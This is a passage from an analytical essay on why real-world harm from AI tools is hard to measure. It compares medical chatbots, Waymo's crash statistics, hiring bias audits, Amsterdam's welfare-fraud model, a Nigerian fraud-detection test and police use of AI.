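Bengio and colleagues took their example of medical models that gave unsafe or ambiguous answers from a study of more than 300,000 "real interactions", *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, Miller and colleagues, 2025). However, the callers in that study were more than 6,000 US clinicians, mostly nurses, rather than patients. They tested an AI phone agent called Polaris and flagged its mistakes. Polaris gives patients information, follows up on their care and handles administration, but does not diagnose. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), who work for Hippocratic AI, the company that makes Polaris, confirm in *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* that these calls took place before deployment.

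After each call, the company's nurses reviewed any concern the caller flagged, and doctors settled the difficult cases. Over four versions, the share of correct advice rose from about 80% to 99.38%, and the share of advice that risked severe harm fell to 0.00%. This is good evidence that professionals can find dangerous faults before release if enough of them try, but it doesn't show how well a test predicts what happens to patients.

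These figures are also less precise than they look. For what seems to be the same final version, Mukherjee and colleagues report that 99.58% of the advice was correct, with a 95% interval of 99.53% to 99.63%. The earlier paper's 99.38% falls outside that interval and would mean about 50% more errors.

The interval implies roughly 64,000 calls for the final version. Even with no severe errors in those calls, the true rate could be as high as about 0.005% by the 3/n rule, or about 470 cases in the 10 million patient calls the company has since reported. This bound also assumes that callers noticed every dangerous answer, because the reviewers only looked at flagged calls. A nurse playing a patient also knows which symptoms matter and how to describe them.

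Written medical exams don't test speech recognition, so they miss some errors that occur on real calls before the model starts reasoning. Mukherjee and colleagues describe software that transcribes the Spanish "sí" as the letter C, which can lead to a wrong clinical confirmation. General-purpose Arabic speech recognition often gets more than 30% of the words in medicine names wrong.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

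*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, shows more directly how a good test result can fail to carry over when people use a model. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

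When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as people with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

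In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, partly because people left out important facts. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. The models also suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions, of which only 34% were correct, and users were poor at choosing among them. When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

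Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80% while users' success rate was below 20%. They also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time, but their accuracy on each scenario was only weakly related to people's. For naming conditions, there was no relationship.

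Most medical evaluations are still far from real use. OpenEvidence's *Systematic Review of 519 Evaluations of LLMs Used in Healthcare* summarises a review of studies from 2022 to 2024. Of those studies, 5% used real patient data and almost 45% tested medical knowledge. Tests that imitate a consultation are an improvement. In one described by Harvard Medical School, four models did well on exam-style questions but worse in conversation. But the results with simulated patients in the randomised study suggest that these tests can also overestimate how well models perform in real use.

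The study has limits. None of the participants was ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might panic. The models date from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions, though Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher scores will help users. The study also measured wrong decisions, which are a hazard, but not the injuries that might follow.

### Missed cases and late outcomes

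Doctors usually discover a false alarm when they order a test and find nothing, but they may never learn of a missed diagnosis. Suppose 50 of a hospital's patients have a blood clot in the lung, and a prediction tool flags 40 of them. The other ten go home. Four return to the same hospital and are diagnosed, and six go elsewhere or die without a diagnosis. The hospital's records will show that the tool caught 40 of 44 clots, or 91%, when it actually caught 40 of 50, or 80%.

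To learn the true figure, the hospital would have to scan a random sample of the patients the tool did not flag. If 1% of them have clots, a sample of 300 would include about three patients with clots. The scans would be expensive and would expose nearly 300 people without clots to radiation.

Some conditions, such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), are easier to check because they develop in hospital and appear in the patient's record. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, sold a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of US hospitals used. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

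The researchers measured the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. The developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the result in Michigan was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. About seven of every eight alerts were false, and staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the alerts.

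Many outcomes take far longer to appear than sepsis does. In one programme that Mukherjee and colleagues describe, Polaris called people about bowel cancer screening, and 18.2% of Spanish speakers agreed to a home test, compared with 7.1% of English speakers. Screening is meant to prevent deaths from cancer, and a difference in deaths would take years to show. By then, the company will probably have replaced the model several times.

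Companies therefore report things they can measure sooner, such as completed calls and patient satisfaction. These figures often leave out the people for whom the system worked worst. Polaris contacted 1,627 patients to help them prepare for a colonoscopy, and the 460 who rated it gave it an average of 8.65 out of 10. The other 72% gave no rating, and they may have been just as satisfied or may have hung up.

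### What would have happened without the tool?

A medical tool's harm is the difference between what happens to patients with it and what would have happened without it. The tool's accuracy is a poor guide to that difference when a doctor makes the final decision.

Testing a doctor and an AI tool separately can't show how often the doctor will be right when using the tool. Suppose the doctor alone is right in 80 of 100 cases and the tool in 90. Both are right in 75 cases, only the tool is right in 15, only the doctor is right in five, and both are wrong in five. With the tool, the doctor could be right in anywhere from 75 cases, by following it only when it is wrong, to 95, by always knowing when to follow it.

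Giving doctors AI often improves their performance less than expected. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors using a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it. So doctors can harm patients by ignoring good advice as well as by trusting bad advice, and a regulator that only worries about over-reliance will miss the harm from ignored advice.

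Hospitals also tend to end up without a comparison group. If a hospital starts using a tool for every patient in January, it can compare this winter's patients with last winter's, but the staff, the patients and the infections going round will have changed too. It could instead introduce the tool on randomly chosen wards, but that takes more planning.

With a public chatbot, as in the appendicitis case, it isn't clear what the user would have done without it. Hippocratic AI reports that the latest version of Polaris gave correct advice 99.90% of the time, against 81.16% for human clinicians. The severe harm rate was 0.00% for both, so the comparison doesn't show that Polaris is better at avoiding the errors that matter most.

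### How many miles are enough?

In driving, exposure is easy to define as miles. The US death rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Taking 1.25 as the human rate, the 3/n rule gives the number of miles a fleet must drive without a single death to show that it is no worse:

3 / (1.25 per 100 million miles) = 240 million miles

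A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 11 years without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is below the human rate. A fleet that is safer than people but still causes some deaths needs far more driving. If its true death rate is 20% below the human rate, it must drive about 6 billion miles to have an even chance that the 95% confidence interval for its death rate lies entirely below the human rate.

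Developers cannot do this before release, so they rely on simulation, tests with a safety driver and data on less severe events, which happen more often. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses a safety case to decide whether to release software. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the sample consists of crashes that people caused, so it can't include a kind of crash that only a computer would cause.

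### Disengagements, crash reports and mileage

Three kinds of public record describe how self-driving cars perform once they are on the road. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that people often use these records to make comparisons the data can't support.

California required companies testing autonomous cars on public roads to report their test miles and their disengagements, the occasions when a car left autonomous mode. These figures give a rate of disengagements per mile, but a disengagement isn't a harm. A nervous safety driver who takes over early raises the rate and perhaps prevents crashes, while a company can lower its rate by testing on quiet roads. The reports also excluded testing in simulation, on private roads and in other states. The state's motor vehicle department does not present them as a comparison between companies.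 California has since adopted wider reporting rules, so older and newer figures may not be comparable.

Federal crash reports measure harm more directly, but they don't include the total miles driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. A Standing General Order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires certain manufacturers and operators to report qualifying crashes, including those of cars with "Level 2" driver assistance, which still needs an attentive driver. Most Level 2 reports concern Tesla, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

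Lin and colleagues add that early reports may be wrong, that several reports may describe the same crash, and that some companies learn more about their crashes than others do. Many of the reported crashes are also minor. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour.

Researchers can still learn from crash reports that lack mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars with the mix for human drivers. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share for driverless cars, the cars are probably better at intersections than in other situations. This method works for every company that files reports. But a fleet with twice the human rate of every type of crash would have the same mix as human drivers, so the method can't show whether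 a fleet is safe.

Mileage-based studies compare the crash rates per mile of driverless cars and human drivers. An early one, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covered 7.14 million driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports that it found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark. A 2025 study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

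### Waymo's latest figures

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table gives the number of crashes it had and the number expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts and intervals were calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals don't include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
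|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

These harm figures are much better than those available for most uses of AI. They count actual injuries over a known amount of exposure, and chance can't explain the difference. The main uncertainty is whether the human benchmark is fair.

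Crash rates depend heavily on location. The benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco taxis with Phoenix drivers would show a 66% reduction, but the reduction against San Francisco drivers is 90%. Waymo uses local crash records and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the traffic data are yearly averages.

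Crash reporting also differs between human drivers and Waymo. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human benchmark for injury crashes to account for them. Without that correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction may be somewhat wrong for these cities, but Waymo's injury crash rate is well below the human benchmark with or without it.

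Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is about the same as its reduction in injury crashes. Since airbags in a Waymo car deploy whether or not anyone is inside, this suggests that Waymo's lower injury rate isn't explained by its cars sometimes being empty.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low bar, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports an insurance study in which self-driving cars, over 25.3 million miles, had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference. Nobody has a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because no one records how many miles they drive.

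The reduction in serious injuries is the least certain figure. It is based on about three crashes, and Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. There are also too few crashes to tell whether the newest software is better or worse than the average of all versions so far.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, though that rate includes motorways, which the comparison leaves out. Waymo may have enough miles fairly soon, since its total was 170.7 million at the end of 2025 and grew by about 100 million in the next six months.

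The results apply to the places where the cars have driven. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that Waymo's cars travel only on city roads the company has already mapped. The comparison also includes little or no driving in snow.

Waymo's own staff produced the main analyses, and Waymo collaborated with the reinsurer Swiss Re on the insurance study, which is a reason to be cautious about the results. But the methods have passed peer review, and anyone can download the mileage and match the crashes to the federal reports, so Waymo's results are much easier to check than those of a company that publishes only a conclusion.

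### The evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what must match before anyone uses field data to compare systems. It has five parts, and an evaluator has to start from the claim rather than the available data. The table applies the five parts to Waymo's comparison and to the test calls with Polaris.

| What the evaluator must settle | Waymo's comparison | Polaris test calls |
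|---|---|---|
| Construct: does the measured event represent the claim? | Mostly, since injury crashes are the harm | Partly, since clinicians judged possible harm |
| Exposure: what is the denominator? | Miles, for Waymo and for people | Test calls |
| Domain: where does the claim apply? | City streets in the same areas | Clinicians playing patients |
| Capture: how do events get recorded? | Waymo reports minor contacts, while police miss many human crashes | A caller has to notice and flag the error |
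| Governance: who controls the data, and who can check? | Waymo, with public crash reports and downloadable mileage | The developer |

Small differences in definition can change a result. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash and two crashed vehicles in 200 miles, or one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and then crashes has the same rate of crashed vehicles. An analyst who compares that rate with the human rate of one crash per 200 miles would wrongly conclude that the driverless car is twice as dangerous. Waymo warns that this mistake is easy to make because official summaries often list crashes rather than crashed vehicles.

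Even a good study supports claims only about the comparison it made. Waymo's data support the claim that its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than average drivers on the same streets. They don't support the claim that Waymo is safer than another robotaxi company, or that it would be safe in a Minnesota winter.

Lin and colleagues describe the contract as conceptual and haven't tested it on a set of real decisions. Its main weakness is that it doesn't specify how close a match has to be. Almost every comparison fails at least one part to some degree, so a company's critics could use the contract to reject almost any result. It would be more useful if evaluators also estimated how much each mismatch could change the answer, as with the correction for unreported injuries.

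### What driving has and medicine lacks

Driving had a human baseline before the first robotaxi arrived, because police had recorded crashes for decades and governments had estimated how far people drive. Doctors' missed diagnoses mostly go unrecorded, so medicine has no comparable record of how often they happen, and a hospital that wants a baseline usually has to create one.

The denominator is much harder to establish for public chatbots than inside a hospital, which knows how many patients its model has scored. Bean and colleagues cite a survey in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month. Only the developers can count these conversations, and even they can't easily tell whether a question comes from a worried patient or a student doing homework.

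Compulsory reporting also works better for cars than for medicine, because a crash makes noise, damages something and usually involves a second person who may complain. In the United States, medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, but someone has to suspect the product first. The rule usually doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots, because they aren't normally classed as medical devices.

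Medicine has a large advantage because researchers can randomise. Bean and colleagues needed less than two months of data collection and 1,298 people to compare three chatbots with ordinary searching. Waymo needed millions of miles and a carefully adjusted benchmark, and sceptics can still question the adjustment. A hospital that randomises its wards largely avoids that problem.

The good figures in driving also depend heavily on one company's choices. The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo publishes its miles voluntarily, and a competitor could keep its own secret. Regulators could easily fix this by requiring companies to report miles by city alongside crashes. A similar rule for chatbots, requiring companies to report the number of health conversations, would supply the denominator for an injury rate, but someone would still have to find the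 injured patients.

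## What is hard to measure in hiring, lending, welfare and policing?

When software helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or a visit from a fraud investigator, the harm is a wrong or unequal decision about a person. This harm leaves much less evidence than a car crash. For example, when a bank refuses someone a loan, its records don't show whether she would have repaid it.

### Nobody sees what refused applicants would have done

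Suppose a bank's model approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of the 700 default. The bank knows that 5% of its approvals were mistakes, but the number of mistakes among its 300 refusals could be anything from zero to 300. It could check whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but those who found another lender were probably more likely to repay than the rest.

A more reliable method is to lend to a random sample of the people the model would refuse. If the bank lends to 100 of them and 60 repay, then about 60% of the model's refusals are mistakes, with a 95% interval of 50% to 69%. The test also leaves the bank with 40 bad loans and the borrowers with debts they can't pay. An employer could more cheaply interview a few rejected applicants chosen at random, but it would learn much less from an interview than from a year of employing them.

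Fraud detection has the opposite gap. A welfare office investigates the people its software flags and learns which flags were wrong, but it rarely checks the people the software didn't flag.

### Past decisions stand in for the truth

When outcome data is missing, developers often train and test a model on past decisions by officials or recruiters instead. A hiring model that copied every past decision would score 100% on such a test, even if some of those decisions were wrong.

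Amsterdam trained Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation, on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. If caseworkers had wrongly labelled migrants "investigation worthy" more often than other people, the model would have learned to do the same, and a bias test using the same labels could have missed the bias.

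### Missing group data

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, so a tester often can't tell who belongs to which group. Suppose software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.80. Another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/150 and the ratio 0.53. If they were all women and the software selected them, the rate would be 90/150 and the ratio 1.20.

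*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) uses this method to calculate bounds for real audits. Suppose the software selected *s* of a group's *a* known applicants, and another *x* applicants are of unknown group. The group's true selection rate then lies between s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x). The researchers acknowledge that the extremes are unlikely. But collecting more applications doesn't narrow the bounds if the same share of people leave the question blank.

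### People who don't know they were harmed

A rejected applicant usually gets a short email with no reasons, and people under investigation may know just as little. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes a European city where an automated system puts hundreds of welfare recipients under investigation every year, and few of them realise it scored them. Complaints are therefore a very poor measure of the harm these decisions cause.

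### Why one model can't be fair by every measure

Even if a bank knew which refused applicants would have repaid, it would still have to decide what "fair" means. In the table, the share of applicants who would repay, called the base rate, is 80% in group A and 60% in group B. The bank can make its error rates equal for the two groups, or it can set a stricter cut-off for group B so that approved applicants in both groups are equally likely to repay.

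| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equally reliable approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 | 600 |
| Would default | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Approved and repay | 720 | 540 | 420 |
| Approved and default | 60 | 120 | 35 |
| Good applicants refused | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Defaulters approved | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Defaults among approved | 7.7% | 18.2% | 7.7% |

The bank generally can't give two groups both the same error rates and the same default rate among approved applicants. Let p be the share of a group's applicants who would repay, T the share of those applicants the bank approves, and F the share of would-be defaulters it approves. For every approved applicant who repays, F(1 − p) / (Tp) approved applicants default. If T and F are the same for both groups, this ratio is the same only if p is also the same or if F is zero, meaning the model never approves a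 defaulter.

Choosing a measure of fairness therefore means choosing between harms. The stricter cut-off denies 120 people in group B a loan they would have repaid, and it saves 85 others from a debt they couldn't pay. Equal error rates do better under the four-fifths rule here, with a ratio of approval rates of 0.85 instead of 0.58, but the rule doesn't measure either harm.

A more accurate model reduces the conflict. If the bank approved only 10% of defaulters in both groups and still approved 90% of good applicants, defaults among approved applicants would be 2.7% in group A and 6.9% in group B. Real banks also don't know the base rates.

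### Hiring: New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit and they give the required notices (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). Each year, an independent auditor must compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' selection rates, so a tool can pass with any ratio.

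Few audits appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 in the first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for information on 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and by early November 2024 had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, had published one.

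Nobody outside the companies can tell whether most employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which a missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law, uses an exempt tool or uses no tool.

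Employers' discretion probably also affects which results the public sees. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that the students found were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fell short of the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A company with a bad result has good reason not to publish, since a ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring software in general, although this doesn't prove that employers hid bad ones.

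The results in the larger collection look worse. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, though this figure counts whole audits and so isn't comparable with nine out of 386 single ratios. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several for most. Where an audit gave the number missing, the researchers calculated bounds on the ratios and found that 70% could have been below 0.8. That figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants belong to each group in the same proportions as the known ones.

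Some audits barely reflected how anyone used the tool. The law lets employers pool their data with other companies' and, if there isn't enough historical data, use "test data" instead. In at least one audit, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such a test would find roughly equal results across demographic groups for any tool, however biased. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors may need synthetic data to get statistically significant results when an employer never recorded its applicants' demographics.

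Official checks of the audits were unreliable too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller. The city had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same 32. The city mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the state's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department.

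The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement now that the department has more money and staff (*Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026). The city also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

### Welfare: a scandal that is still hard to count

The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over the childcare benefits scandal, in which falsely accused parents had to repay thousands of euros each. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that officials treated dual nationality as a risk factor.

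Years later, the number of victims is still in dispute. Pulitzer Center puts the number of wrongly accused parents at nearly 35,000. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that 68,376 people had come forward by January 2024, and that the finance ministry had recognised 33,335 of them as victims after a quick check. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reported that at least 20,000 people who had received €30,000 or more were not victims. An assessor has little hope of predicting such a number before launch if a government with its own tax records can't settle how many people it harmed.

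### Welfare: Amsterdam's careful pilot

Amsterdam designed Smart Check to avoid another scandal. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and past benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. People could trace its scores back to those facts. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

An investigation can harm people even if it finds nothing, because officials may demand their bank statements or visit their homes. The city therefore tested whether the model wrongly flagged some groups more than others. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the model's first version.

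| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on Dutch applicants by the last measure and on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

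To do this, its staff changed how much weight different past cases had in training. The gap between applicants of Western and non-Western nationality almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other people grew. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists the bias analysis among the pilot's advantages.

From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, and the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city announced in November 2023 that it would shelve the project.

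Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a cut-off score that was too low, which the city could easily have raised, but this doesn't explain the change in who was wrongly flagged. Chance may have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 100 women and 82 men from groups of equal size, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 9% fewer women than men to 63% more.

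Before the pilot, the city had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, the same pattern the model later showed. But the model replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, so the city had no current caseworker figures to compare with the model's. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have provided those figures.

Amsterdam still did better than most organisations that deploy such systems. It named a harm, measured how often it happened to each group and stopped when the results were bad. But the bias test before launch was wrong, and the city learned this by investigating real people. Hilde Weerts, in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that one can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred. Smart Check partly supports this view, though the earlier test caught the first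 version's bias before it harmed anyone.

In 2022 the Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients, argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate. No version of the test could have resolved this objection, because it would have applied even if wrong flags had been distributed perfectly evenly.

### Financial crime: a test written for Nigeria

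Since March 2026, Nigeria's central bank has required financial institutions to adopt automated systems against money laundering and fraud. It also requires yearly audits after deployment but doesn't specify any test before purchase. Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho (2026) propose such a test in *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems*. They argue that the usual safety benchmarks contain nothing resembling a Nigerian bank alert, so they can't show whether a model mistakes one for a scam.

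Their test kit covers eight kinds of fraud common in Nigeria, including SIM swaps (taking over someone's phone number), predatory loan apps and fake government payments. One part has 150 messages for a model to label as safe, suspicious or scam. The safe ones imitate alerts from real Nigerian banks. The other part has 160 requests for help with fraud, some presented as fiction or staff training.

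The researchers tested six commercial models with no instructions, with general safety instructions, and with instructions that named Nigerian banks and described local fraud. With no instructions, Mistral Small flagged 84.8% of the genuine bank messages as suspicious or scams, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini flagged 81.8%. General instructions cut these rates to 45.5% and 39.4%, but with the Nigerian instructions both were 48.5%. There were only 66 genuine messages, so the increases amount to two messages for Mistral Small and six for GPT-4o mini, and may be due to chance.

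xAI's Grok 3 Mini did best overall with the Nigerian instructions, flagging 9.1% of genuine messages and missing 3.4% of scams. Even that could be hard to live with. If 1% of 10,000 messages were scams, the model would catch about 97 of them and raise about 900 false alarms, so roughly nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong. The test hides this because nearly half of its clearly labelled messages are scams.

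The evaluation cost less than $2.50 in model usage fees, so it would be hard for a company to argue that it can't afford one. The labour cost more. A local expert reviewed every label, and the team made 24 corrections, partly because real Nigerian banks send messages that look odd to outsiders. The researchers didn't measure agreement between reviewers, and one person graded all 2,880 answers to the fraud requests. The messages are invented and in English, although Nigerian scammers also write in Pidgin.

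Under the proposal, companies would report their false alarm rate on genuine local messages, how often the model refuses to help with fraud, and how local instructions change the results. The lightest tier would require only the labelling test. The strictest tier, for fraud detection systems, would also require tests with fraud requests and all three sets of instructions, plus an independent check. Companies would therefore report definite, measured rates, but the proposal doesn't set a false alarm rate above which a bank may not buy the system. It also leaves out credit decisions, for which a local test would need repayment records from Nigerian borrowers.

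### Policing: is there any evidence to consult?

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that police forces have "no pre-deployment evidence base to consult" when they adopt general-purpose AI. A developer who builds a tool for one task, such as matching faces, has to define a correct answer and collect examples of it. The developer can then measure the tool's error rate and break it down by ethnicity or sex. A force that asks a chatbot to summarise a witness statement does none of this work. There is no agreed definition of a correct summary, and a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

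Bias is also harder to find in text written by a model. The model might describe one suspect as "aggressive" and another, from a different ethnic group, as "distressed" for the same behaviour, and the difference would not show up in an error rate. The usual safeguard is to have an officer check the output. But to notice that a summary omits something important, the officer has to read the original statement, which takes the time the software was supposed to save.

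Face recognition is a narrow tool, and testers can measure its accuracy by photographing volunteers, because they then know which pictures show the same person. A police force can use the results to estimate the consequences before it switches the cameras on. Suppose the cameras scan 50,000 people, 20 of whom are wanted. If the software finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly matches 0.1% of the rest, it will raise about 68 alerts, 50 of them wrong. Police chiefs can debate whether that is acceptable, but they also need to know whether the 0.1% holds for their own cameras, lighting and crowds.

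Other narrow tools support the argument less well. A model that predicts reoffending usually learns from arrests or convictions, which partly reflect where police patrol and whom they stop, so its error rate may be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Smart Check had known error rates for each group, but those rates changed when it was used. Relins and Birks acknowledge that narrow tools have a poor record in criminal justice. They argue more convincingly that people can discover when such tools fail. Each of Smart Check's outputs was a yes or a no, so Amsterdam could calculate that it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men.

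General-purpose models can also give yes-or-no outputs. Relins and Birks argue that a tool built on such a model counts as general-purpose however narrow its task, but the Nigerian researchers measured error rates for six of these models by making them choose between three labels. A police force could measure error rates in the same way for a model that sorts incoming reports by urgency. Relins and Birks's argument is much more convincing for summaries and intelligence assessments.

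Even for summaries, a police force could collect some evidence before relying on them. Officers could compare 300 summaries of old statements with the originals and count how many left out a fact that mattered to the case. If they found none, the true rate of such omissions would probably be below 1%. But they would have to agree on which facts matter, and they might not know who will later use a summary and for what. Relins and Birks give the example of a routine incident summary that a supervisor later reads when deciding whether to act on a safeguarding concern.

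They recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there are methods and findings "sufficient to characterize" how it behaves in particular policing tasks. They consider this work feasible, and expect forces to find it hard to give up the tools once staff depend on them. But they don't say what error rate would be low enough to end the pause, so a chief constable and a civil liberties group could accept the same test results and still disagree about whether to end it.

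## What is hard to measure in general-purpose chatbots and agents?

A police force can list the tasks it gives a chatbot, but the developer can't list everything the chatbot is used for, because people use the same product to plan meals, write code and decide whether to leave a marriage. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. The largest categories were practical guidance (28.8%), looking for information (24.4%) and writing (23.9%), while relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages. But ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so 1.9% would be about 23 million messages a week even if each user sent only one.

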